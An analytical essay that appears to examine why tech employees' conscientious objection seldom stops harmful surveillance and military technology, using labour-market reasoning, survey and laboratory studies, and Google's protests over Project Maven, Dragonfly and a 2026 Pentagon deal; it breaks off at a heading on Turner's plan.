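# Why tech employees' conscientious objection is not enough to constrain harmful technology, and what other institutions must do

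## What conscientious objection at work is, and what it can be expected to do

Conscientious objection is a refusal to take part in a task because one judges it seriously wrong. The term is mainly used for conscripts who refuse to fight, and for doctors and nurses who refuse to carry out certain procedures. Since the late 2010s, some employees of technology companies have also called themselves conscientious objectors, after refusing to work on image recognition for military drones or on a censored search engine for China. Some of them hope that such refusals will keep harmful systems out of use. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what objecting involves, since an objector, strictly speaking, need not try to stop anyone else from doing the work.

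### Objection and its neighbours

Suppose a company sells record-keeping software to police forces. One force keeps a database of custody photographs and wants its officers to be able to upload a stranger's picture and get a name. A manager asks an engineer to add the face matching. The engineer believes the police will use it on people who have done nothing but walk past a camera, so she refuses to build it.

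An engineer who refuses a task on grounds of conscience, tells her manager so, and goes on with her other work is a conscientious objector and nothing more. Philosophers' definitions fit her only roughly, because they were written mostly with the state in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines conscientious objection as refusing to conform to a rule, mandate or legal directive out of personal opposition to it. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher wrote of noncompliance with a legal injunction or an administrative order. A manager's instruction has no such legal force, and the engineer risks her job rather than prison. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which draws on sessions with students, describes how the conversation with her manager may go. Her objection may be enough to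 change the request, or the manager may reply that this is her job. If she still refuses, the employer may threaten to dismiss her, and an engineer with a mortgage or a family may well stop objecting at that point.

She has other options. She and some colleagues might petition the company to drop the feature. A petition is a request to whoever makes the decision, so she could sign it and still write the matching code. The group might strike, stopping all their work, including work nobody objects to, until the company gives way. Or she might resign in protest and say publicly why. If she resigns without giving a reason, she has still refused, but the company may never learn why she left.

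A whistleblower needs information to report. Suppose she finds that the force has kept photographs of people it never charged, against its own rules. She can report this to the company's lawyers, a regulator or a journalist, whether or not she refused the task. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* uses the phrase "internal reporting" instead of "whistleblowing" for reports that stay inside the organisation. Using "whistleblowing" for both internal and external reports is more convenient, because what matters is whether the person who hears the report can act on it.

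Civil disobedience requires breaking a law. On Rawls's account it is public, nonviolent and conscientious, and usually aims to change a law or policy. The engineer would be practising it if she sat down in the doorway of police headquarters and waited to be arrested. Sabotage has a different purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, activists drive spikes into trees mainly to stop or delay the felling, not to persuade anyone. To sabotage the feature, the engineer would accept the assignment and write the matcher so that it fails. This is almost the reverse of conscientious objection, in which she would refuse the assignment. Sabotage is also the only one of these courses of action that affects the system directly. After any of the others, the company will still build the feature unless somebody changes their mind or nobody else can do the work.

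People mix these courses, and Rawls conceded that in practice no sharp line separates civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, almost 3,000 technology workers signed the Never Again pledge, promising not to help build databases that would let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin. Baecker recounts in *Conscientious objector tech workers* that they also promised to raise such matters with management, protest, blow the whistle and, if necessary, resign.

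Plain refusal is the hardest of all these to count. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft in American newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025. Anonymous leaks made up 22 per cent, passive internal protests such as petitions another 22 per cent, and lawsuits 16 per cent. Abdalla's summary of possible actions ranges from quitting quietly to sabotage, but has no separate entry for declining a task and staying in the job. Newspapers would seldom hear of that anyway. The cases that come to light are those in which somebody went further than refusing, so nobody has a good idea how often an engineer declines a task and a colleague quickly takes it over.

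### The military and medical models

Conscripts and doctors, unlike engineers, have a recognised way to refuse. The Selective Service System, the agency that would run an American draft, describes the military procedure in *Conscientious Objectors*. A man who claims the status explains his beliefs to a local board. The beliefs may be religious or moral, but not political or self-interested. If the board accepts him and he objects only to bearing arms, he serves in the forces without weapons. If he objects to all military service, he does civilian work for 24 months, the same term as a conscript's. The agency's *National Alternative Service Program* lists hospital care, firefighting and conservation among the suitable jobs. The Second World War continued while nearly 12,000 American draftees did alternative service, including soil conservation, forestry and mental health care.

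In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court discussed two reasons for exempting conscientious objectors from military service. One is practical, since nobody can turn a sincere objector into an effective soldier. The other is respect for conscience and for the hard choice that conscription forces on him. Neither reason concerns the people attacked in the war.

The Court went on to hold that the exemption covers only those who oppose all war, so two men who objected only to the Vietnam War lost. It reasoned that an objection to one war may rest on any of countless facts, is hard to separate from ordinary political disagreement, and may lapse as events change, so officials could hardly judge such claims evenhandedly. The justices also gave some weight to a national commission's fear that excusing selective objectors would weaken the resolve of men who served despite their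 doubts. The exemption therefore excluded roughly those refusals that might have hindered a particular war. An engineer who will build a payroll system but not a face-matching system is a selective objector in the same sense.

Medicine allows selective objection more readily, but attaches duties to it. The General Medical Council's *Personal beliefs and medical practice* lets doctors in the United Kingdom opt out of providing a particular procedure. The doctor must then tell the patient that she has a right to see another practitioner and make sure she has enough information to arrange it. If it isn't practical for her to arrange it herself, the doctor must make sure someone does so without delay. Doctors may not refuse life-saving treatment in an emergency. The American Medical Association also gives physicians latitude to follow their conscience, citing the integrity of the physician and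 of the profession, but generally expects those who object to refer the patient. A physician who cannot in conscience make a referral should offer impartial guidance on how to find the service.

Some objectors readily accept this bargain. For *How Are Healthcare Providers Conscientiously Objecting to Abortion in Australia?*, Merner, Haining and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 people, though only four were clinicians who called themselves objectors. A Queensland nurse described a colleague who disapproved of abortion but helped First Nations women get one, because she reasoned that refusing would not stop abortions and would only leave the women with culturally unsafe ones. Other clinicians refused to refer patients because they thought a referral would make them complicit. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *World Medical Association Affirms Conscience Rights* makes that argument by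 analogy, saying that most people would see something wrong with a man who declines to falsify your tax return but sends you to someone who will.

Legislators and professional bodies designed the rules for conscientious objection in the military and in medicine to protect objectors' consciences, not to prevent the act they object to. When a conscript or a doctor refuses, someone else goes to the front or performs the procedure.

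Refusals can still obstruct services, whatever the designers of the rules intended. *Structural barriers to medically indicated abortion in Germany*, a study based on interviews with providers, found that refusals reduce the services available, especially after 14 weeks of pregnancy, and that hospitals also refuse as institutions. Argentina's rules allow only individuals to object, and *Factors associated with provider unwillingness to perform induced abortion in Argentina* describes the limits there as an attempt to stop refusals from unduly restricting access. Refusals obstruct access where few others are willing to step in, and the authorities treat this as a defect to fix.

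The engineer has no duty to refer the work to someone else. An objecting clinician has that duty because a patient needs lawful care, but the people in the custody photographs have not asked for a face matcher. In any case, her manager will reassign the work if she refuses it.

### Clean hands and prevention

An engineer who refuses to build a face search tool for the police may want to avoid taking part in harm, or she may want to prevent it. Refusing achieves the first aim whatever the police do later, but she achieves the second only if they never get the tool from her company or any other.

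Objectors often want both to avoid complicity and to change what their employer does, without separating the two aims. When Microsoft employees protested in 2018 against a $19.4 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, they wrote "we refuse to be complicit" and in the same letter called on the company to stop the work, as The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* reported. Jack Poulson, a scientist, left Google over its project for a censored Chinese search engine. In *I Used to Work for Google. I Am a Conscientious Objector*, reposted by Bollettino ADAPT, he recalls that he first spent a month trying to change what Google did, arguing inside the company for clear ethical limits with his resignation letter in hand.

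A person has reason not to commit a wrong even if somebody else will commit it anyway, and the draft and medical exemptions both rest on something like that thought. Technology workers are also unusually free to act on it. In the Internet Health Report's *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at KU Leuven, calls their ability to get up, walk out and look for another job a superpower. The labour-law blog OnLabor is less optimistic. It argues that workers may well have the same objection to their next employer, since a number of technology companies profit from contracts with ICE and many develop technology for war.

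This report judges conscientious objection by whether it prevents harm. By that standard, a refusal fails if the harmful system keeps running, even if the refusal was admirable and left the engineer blameless.

### The harm, and who decides on it

A surveillance system identifies, tracks or profiles people, and it can do harm even when it works perfectly. If the police correctly match every face at a demonstration, some people will stay away from the next one. A discriminatory system puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. If face-matching software wrongly matches Black women more often than white men, more innocent Black women will have to explain themselves to an officer.

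Greater accuracy could reduce the discrimination, but it would also make the surveillance more effective. An engineer who objects to the discrimination could stay on the project and test the matcher for unequal errors. If she refuses, she leaves that testing to someone who may care less about it. She can repair much less by staying if she objects to the surveillance, because the fault is in the project's purpose.

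Deployment means putting a system to use on real people, and several parties stand between it and the person who writes the code:

- The developer builds the matcher.
- The vendor, which may be the same company or one that licenses the code, decides whether to sell it, to whom and on what terms.
- The customer, here the police force or the city that funds it, decides whether to buy, whose photographs go in and which searches to allow.
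- The operator, an officer at a screen, decides whom to look for and what to do about a match.

An engineer's refusal directly affects only the building of a technology, and she may not even know about the rest of the process. KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* (2019) describes Clarifai, a start-up whose image recognition helped websites filter out nudity and doctors spot disease. The company then took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by applying computer vision to drones in the campaign against ISIS. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, maintained that he had briefed everyone on the project before they wrote any code, but an employee who worked on it said that many of the people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for.

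Liz O'Sullivan, whose job included explaining Clarifai's product to customers, had by then concluded that she could not change the company's direction. In January 2019 she sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter asking who the company was selling to and whether it would vet how its technology was used. A week later, by her account, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in weapons, including autonomous ones. Zeiler does not deny this. He explained that Clarifai would not build missiles, but that he expected its technology to reach autonomous weapons through the Defense Department and other contractors, several steps away from anyone at Clarifai.

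O'Sullivan, who describes herself as a conscientious tech objector, quit the day after the meeting. She knew what the technology would be used for, and she accepted the consequences of refusing to work on it. Her refusal could have prevented the harm only if she had also been hard to replace, Clarifai had dropped the work and not resumed it, and no rival had been ready to take it on.

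## Whether one engineer's refusal can stop a project

An engineer who refuses to build a harmful system can keep it out of use, with no help from anyone else, only if six things are true:

1. She knows what the system will be used for.
2. She can bear the cost of refusing.
3. Her employer would find it hard to replace her.
4. Her employer gives way.
5. The concession lasts.
6. No rival takes the work.

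According to the argument that refusal is not enough, these six conditions seldom all hold at once, even if each is likely on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition holds 70 per cent of the time and is independent of the others. All six then hold about 12 per cent of the time (0.7 to the sixth power). In reality the conditions are connected. An irreplaceable engineer is probably well paid, so she can better afford to refuse, and her employer has more reason to listen. The chance that all six conditions hold may be much higher than 12 per cent for her, and is probably lower for a junior programmer on a large team.

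The last three conditions depend on what the employer and its competitors do next. The first three concern the engineer and her job.

### Knowing what the work is for

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. He would still hold individuals responsible for what they contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excused them.

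Thompson was thinking about blame after the event, but divided work also hinders refusal beforehand, because it keeps engineers from knowing what they are helping to build. For the face matcher that the police wanted, one engineer writes the code that turns a photograph into a string of numbers, another builds a fast search over such strings, and a third designs the page where officers upload pictures. Each piece has harmless uses, and none of the three engineers needs to know whose photographs the police will load.

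Some engineers have to work out a product's purpose for themselves, and may do so only when there is little left to refuse. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews, gathered in 2022, about the ethical concerns of people who write software. One interviewee was improving a telecommunications product when a manager mentioned that the main client was AT&T. From this and what the device did, the staff guessed that its main use was tracking by the National Security Agency. By then the product was already in service and he was only making minor upgrades, so he felt he had no power over it.

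General-purpose AI models make this even harder. A face matcher has a recognisable purpose, but a language model that summarises medical notes can also summarise intercepted messages, and the engineer who trains it does the same work either way. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, argues that even if the military let AI companies dictate how it used their models, the companies could hardly ensure that nobody misused such general software. He adds that AI's part in a given operation may not be obvious.

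OpenAI argues that the limits in its own agreement with the Pentagon are more enforceable than those in earlier agreements, partly because the models run only in the cloud and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay "in the loop". If that works, someone at the company can see at least some of what the Pentagon does with the models. But most of the people who trained them presumably have no clearance, and their cleared colleagues may not be allowed to tell them what the Pentagon is doing.

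An engineer can think it likely that some army will misuse a model without having proof that a particular army will. But that suspicion gives her no particular project to refuse. To act on it, she would have to give up work on general-purpose models altogether, including all the uses she approves of, and few people will do that on a guess.

### Bearing the cost

Several people told Widder and colleagues that the main obstacle was money or the need to support a family. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to find another job quickly or leave the country, and so take whatever they can get. Another, who worked on aid projects, raised a concern, and a director told him that his contract protected him from dismissal but his career in the sector was pretty much over. A third had quit several jobs on ethical grounds and remembered throwing up in the car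 park before work.

Those who found it easier to speak up were often lucky enough to have other financial support. One had received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed his salary. Another had parents who promised to keep him from becoming homeless. Engineers may be fairly similar in conscience, but because their savings differ, an employer will hear disproportionately from those who can afford to speak.

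Employees give up much less by asking for a transfer than by resigning. One respondent got a transfer easily because he was senior and had many other projects to choose from, and another worked at a company where nobody had to work on military software. But an employer can easily grant a transfer when it has someone else to do the work. A respondent who moved to another project said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

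People also say they are less willing to object in ways that give them more to lose. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that 524 machine-learning researchers answered at least in part in September and October 2019. The survey asked 289 of them about surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and 115 opposed other researchers working on it. Of those 115, 74 per cent said they would actively avoid such a project if their own organisation took it up, and 72 per cent would tell a superior involved in the decision, but only 27 per cent would resign or threaten to.

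Of all 289 respondents, 29 per cent said they would avoid the work and 11 per cent said they would risk their jobs. Both figures probably overstate how many would do so, since answering a survey carries no risk. Most respondents also worked in universities, where people are less likely to lose their jobs for refusing a project.

### Whether someone else will do it

The best-known case of a replaceable objector comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George declines because he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the work will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue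 the research with more zeal.

If only consequences matter, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the research will probably go more slowly. Williams disagreed. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. In his view, requiring George to drop the convictions his life is built around because of what some other chemist would do is an attack on George's integrity.

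That is a good defence of George, but it doesn't slow the research. Anyone who hopes that his refusal will prevent harm has to dispute the older chemist's predictions instead. The rival may not take the job, or may be less zealous than the older chemist expects. And George might not be able to drag his feet for years without being caught or getting used to the work.

The older chemist's reasoning is fairly common in practice. One respondent to Widder and colleagues turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the job badly. According to Albergotti's source, some OpenAI employees wanted the military to have the company's technology so that xAI's competing model, Grok, would not gain an advantage.

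Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) challenges a related excuse, that one person's share is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bowl and plainly harms somebody. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers again lose their entire lunches, but every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that a harm too small to perceive should count as a fraction of the total rather than as nothing.

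If Glover is right, an engineer who writes one component out of 500 can't excuse herself by saying that her part is trivial. But his example of 100 bandits who take a village's food doesn't settle whether her refusal makes a difference when someone else would take her place. If each bandit has a substitute waiting, the village goes hungry even when one bandit stays at home.

How many spare bandits there are is a question for economics. Take a market for engineers who build surveillance tools, with made-up numbers that serve only as an illustration. Ten per cent of the suppliers of this work withdraw for reasons of conscience. The elasticity of supply is 2, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in pay draws 2 per cent more work from everybody else. The elasticity of demand is 0.5 in size, so a 1 per cent rise in pay makes employers buy half a per cent less. Pay has to rise by some percentage p until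 the work on offer matches the work employers want:

−10 + 2p = −0.5p, so p = 4

Pay rises by about 4 per cent and the work done falls by only 2 per cent. The higher pay attracts other people, who do four-fifths of the work the objectors refused. In general, the share left undone is the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities, here 0.5 / 2.5, or one-fifth.

The same fraction applies, on average, to a single engineer. By leaving this market, she reduces the amount of surveillance work done by about a fifth of a job. Usually nobody will see any effect, but occasionally an employer will drop a project that was barely worth doing. On these numbers, her refusal makes some difference, but far less than she might hope.

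Refusal has more effect when the engineer has a rare skill. If the skill takes years to learn, higher pay brings in hardly anyone new, and the supply elasticity might be 0.1. When a tenth of these specialists withdraw, pay rises by nearly 17 per cent and the work done falls by more than 8 per cent. If only one person can do the job, the project has to wait until somebody else learns it.

#### Markets for immoral work

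In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) created labour markets of this kind in a laboratory in Zurich. Their 240 participants first played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at the expense of another player and a donation to UNICEF. Sixty-six lied for gain. The researchers classed the other 174, nearly all of whom told the truth throughout, as more concerned with morality.

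The participants then competed for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to give a client good advice, and in the others it was to write dishonest advice that was likely to cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. When the work was dishonest, the more scrupulous participants asked for it 62 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for those who had lied, and the scrupulous participants' employment rate was 27 percentage points lower. The two types behaved alike when the work was honest. Dishonest work paid 2.58 Swiss francs more on average than honest work, for which pay settled towards 2.90.

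The refusals also cut the amount of harmful work. Groups with honest work averaged nearly six jobs a round, while groups with dishonest work averaged fewer than four. That drop is far bigger than 2 per cent because many more than a tenth of the workers held back, and because the employers could not recruit from outside the group, whereas most real employers can.

The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed the limit on replacement. Computer workers filled any vacancy, so four harmful jobs got done in every round whatever the participants chose. The work involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Anyone hired could give up 0.20 francs to move less money. A participant who cared only about results should therefore have wanted the job, for the reason the older chemist gave George.

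The scrupulous participants again asked for the harmful work less often, 79 per cent of the time against 97 per cent for the others, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be employed in it. Harmful work paid about half a franc more than comparable work that did good. One person left the experiment and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. Some people in George's position evidently agree with Williams, but even the scrupulous participants usually asked for the harmful work, at higher pay.

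The absence of scrupulous workers may affect how the work gets done. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, scrupulous workers took the costly moral option 40 per cent of the time, and the others 16 per cent. That supports the older chemist's warning about the zealous rival. But people hired for harmful jobs reduced the harm more often, by 17 percentage points, than people hired for beneficial jobs increased the benefit, which surprised the researchers. Higher pay seems to explain part of that gap.

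Swiss wage data are consistent with the laboratory experiments. Schneider and colleagues asked people to rate the immorality of various industries, then compared wages, controlling for factors such as age, experience and region. Hourly pay was 7 to 15 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the industries may also differ in other ways. Together, the results suggest that refusal makes harmful employers pay more for labour and may lead them to do somewhat less, but that they can usually stay in business.

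#### What happened to real projects

Refusal stopped the project in some of the cases that Widder and colleagues collected, but not in others. A contractor at a marketing consultancy had to build a model that would find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt. He left, and since he had been the only one with serious software development skills, he could not imagine that the others ever used the model. Another contract worker resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. A third interviewee, who worked on hospital software, told his manager to write him up or fire him because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

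In other cases the employer hired a replacement, as it did with the respondent who regretted not doing the job badly. Widder and colleagues also quote Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, who said that some of his favourite employees had left over its work for ICE, but the contract continued.

These accounts are self-reported by volunteers who had a story to tell, so nobody can tell from them how often a resignation ends a project. The contractor is guessing about what happened to the debt model. Still, it makes sense that the projects that ended depended on one or two people and a nervous client. A large government surveillance contract is seldom in that position.

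An employer could also have easily found willing researchers in 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers about surveillance, and 82 supported others working on it while another 75 were neutral. Even if every opponent had refused, an employer could still have recruited from more than half of the respondents.

### Refusals that work without all six conditions

The debt model shows that the fourth condition is unnecessary when the person refusing is hard enough to replace. The contractor's employer never had to give way, because once the only competent developer had left, it made no difference whether the managers agreed with him.

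An engineer who resigns for reasons of conscience may stop a project by accident. The client that cancelled its contract need not have shared the engineer's objection. He thought his resignation had made the consultancy look incapable of managing the project, and that clients in that position are likely to pull out.

Refusal can delay a project under even fewer conditions. Albergotti reports that OpenAI spent months deliberating over whether its employees would accept military use of ChatGPT before it agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use it for all lawful purposes. Apparently the prospect of objections was enough to slow the decision. The delay prevented any harm that military use would have caused in those months, and a delay can matter a good deal if a court is about to rule or a legislature is about to vote. But the terms OpenAI eventually accepted barred it from setting its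 own restrictions on acceptable use.

Publicity can also lead a customer or regulator to stop a project after the employer has replaced the objector. A refusal reported in the newspapers may embarrass the customer or interest the regulator, much as the protest over Project Maven embarrassed Google. The six conditions apply strictly only to a refusal that has to stop a project by itself, and where one of them fails, the objector needs somebody else to act.

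Sometimes an engineer can also achieve more by staying than by leaving. A machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues that he was worried about a project on face identification, which puts a name to a stranger's face. He never refused the work, but he raised the risks of bias and surveillance and also told his managers that the team was too small for the job. They switched to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

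### Layoffs and code written by AI

Both surveys are now dated. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in 2019, and Widder and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2022, when one interviewee could still say that software developers had little to fear from a recession. He recalled that even after the 2008 crash, every developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two. He thought this security gave engineers a responsibility to be "sticks in the mud about ethics".

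His argument fails if the jobs are scarce. Layoffs make refusal more expensive, because the objector may be out of work for months, and they also give the employer replacements. In the illustrative market, having many unemployed engineers might raise the supply elasticity from 2 to 4. If a tenth of the suppliers again withdrew, the work done would then fall by only about 1 per cent.

If AI systems that write code let employers substitute software for engineers' hours, demand for those hours becomes more sensitive to pay, and its elasticity might rise from 0.5 to 2. With the supply elasticity back at 2, the withdrawal now cuts engineers' hours by 5 per cent instead of 2. But hours no longer measure how much surveillance software gets built, because the AI writes what the engineers do not, so the larger cut does not mean that refusal has become more powerful. If an engineer refuses to add the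 face matcher, the manager may need only a colleague willing to give an AI system the instructions and check the result, rather than another engineer to do the task.

Even if ordinary programmers lose leverage, some people will remain hard to replace, including the specialists who train the most capable models. Their refusal might matter more than before, since one model can serve thousands of customers. OpenAI's months of deliberation suggest that at least one leading developer still took its staff's opinions seriously in 2026. Albergotti also notes that Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms gave its competitors a way to recruit employees who oppose military work.

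Automation can also remove potential objectors among the people who use a system. An intelligence analyst can balk at searching through private messages or ranking people as targets, but if a model does the task, there is no analyst to object. Commercial models do decline some requests, because their developers trained them to. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, would not help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

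The Pentagon has tried to buy models that refuse fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that called for models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the wording came from an early draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon now also denies that any active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but poor evidence that it got them.

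The wording concerned refusals by the model, not by OpenAI's employees, but it is also relevant to the employees' leverage. Someone at the developer has to train a model to decline less often, and that person could refuse. She would in effect be objecting on behalf of all the analysts whose work the model takes over. But if a colleague can do the same training, her refusal will prevent it only if the colleague refuses too.

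## Group protest at Google from 2018 to 2026: what it won and what lasted

A large group of employees meets some of the six conditions more easily than one engineer does. Somebody in the group will probably know what a project is for, and an employer can't quickly replace 4,000 people. But the group doesn't control whether the employer concedes, whether the concession lasts, or whether a rival takes the work. Google staff won a protest over military work in 2018 but lost one on similar grounds in 2026.

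### Project Maven

Google's contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone programme, was worth $9 million. Many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI, a military cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that when staff found out about the Maven contract, about 4,000 of them signed a petition calling on Google to cancel it and promise never to build technology for war. In April 2018 executives discussed the matter with some of the employees who had written the petition while other employees watched, but this did little to calm the staff. Several employees resigned.

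Nine software engineers also refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines that hold government data and all of Google's others. Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts. The refusal surprised the engineers' bosses, and coworkers began calling them the Group of Nine. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the work was not very difficult and that Google could easily have found other people to do it. But the nine were influential with the rest of the staff, and the company did not want to alienate them or go around them.

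In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published its AI Principles, which included a list of things it would not build. That October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

Google clearly gave way, but it's harder to say which part of the protest caused this, since the petition, the resignations, the nine engineers' protest and the bad press all came within a few months. Boag and colleagues borrow labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that workers need more power to win concessions that cost the employer more. Google could easily afford to give up $9 million. JEDI would have been a real loss, but Google was not certain to win it.

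### Maven without Google

The Pentagon carried on with Maven. Clarifai, O'Sullivan's former employer, had also worked on the programme, and other companies were willing to do so. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in the field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

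The Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for commanders and greatly speeds up the choice of targets. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. About 50,000 people used the system in January 2026, and more than 100,000 did by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make the system a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

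Palantir has since gained other work. In an August 2026 memo, the Pentagon told agencies to find uses for the company's software. The work is worth up to $244 million, and no other company could bid for it (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*).

The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract is more than 100 times the value of Google's. That comparison exaggerates the programme's growth, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend and the current system does far more than analyse drone video. Even so, the sixth condition failed almost completely. Google's departure may have slowed the programme for a while, since its engineers were among the best in the field, but any delay did not protect the people identified as targets using Maven in 2026.

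### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018, two months after Google gave up Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was secretly working on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter. Jack Poulson, the scientist who had argued against the project internally for a month, resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values" (quoted in Abdalla). He then went from objector to whistleblower, writing to US senators about what the project involved.

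Google also faced pressure from powerful people outside the company. Senators from both parties questioned Google about the plan, human rights groups campaigned against it, and in October Vice President Mike Pence publicly called on Google to end it. The Intercept reported in December that Google's privacy staff had complained about the project's use of search data from a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and that the engineers then lost access to the data. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

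Abdalla counts the cancellation, along with the end of Google's Maven contract, among the quick successes of worker activism. But the protesting workers can claim only part of the credit. Google's privacy staff could block the use of data, a power petitioners don't have, and Google would have had to defy leading politicians of both American parties to continue.

Dragonfly's cancellation has also lasted better than Google's promises about weapons. One likely reason is that the American government agreed with the protesters about Dragonfly but disagrees with them about military AI. The gain was still limited. Google's staff kept their company out of Chinese censorship, but banned pages were no easier to find because people in China went on searching with Baidu, which also censors its results.

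### How long the pledges lasted

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the armed forces in other ways. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had made its own promises, which Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, lists in an essay for the newsletter Transformer, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. According to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, the terms of the sale ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology. In 2018 the laboratory also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Hassabis signed the pledge personally.

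While these promises were still in force, Google signed a contract that made it much harder to give way to its staff again. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that neither company may shut the service down or deny it to particular government bodies. Abdalla mentions contract clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers as one reason protests now succeed less often. Under such a clause, even executives who agreed with a petition would have to break the contract to act on it. Employees would need to object before the company signed, but they often learn of a deal only afterwards.

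Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against Nimbus. That year, DeepMind staff also wrote to their managers asking for a new governance body and a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who helped write the announcement, has argued that Google needs to work with democratic governments and has said that nothing about the principles changed. Turner replies that this cannot be true, since Hassabis announced the changes himself. The weapons pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Google ended it without a vote or a court case, and did not have to consult the 4,000 people whose petition had produced it.

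### The Pentagon deal of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused, and the Pentagon retaliated. OpenAI agreed in February. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees publicly asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work, and Google signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A few days later the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks.

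In the aftermath, Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. A DeepMind researcher told her anonymously that the number of signatures had risen to about 1,000.

That is a much smaller share of the company than in 2018. Boag and colleagues say that 20,000 people were over a quarter of Google's workforce late that year, so the 4,000 who signed the Maven petition were about 5 per cent of it. Google had 140,000 employees by 2021. If it has not shrunk since, the 1,000 who signed in 2026 were at most 0.7 per cent. The same researcher said that Google never clearly told employees about the negotiations or the contract, and that many still did not know of either. The smaller share therefore doesn't prove that staff care less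 about military work than they did.

#### Turner's plan

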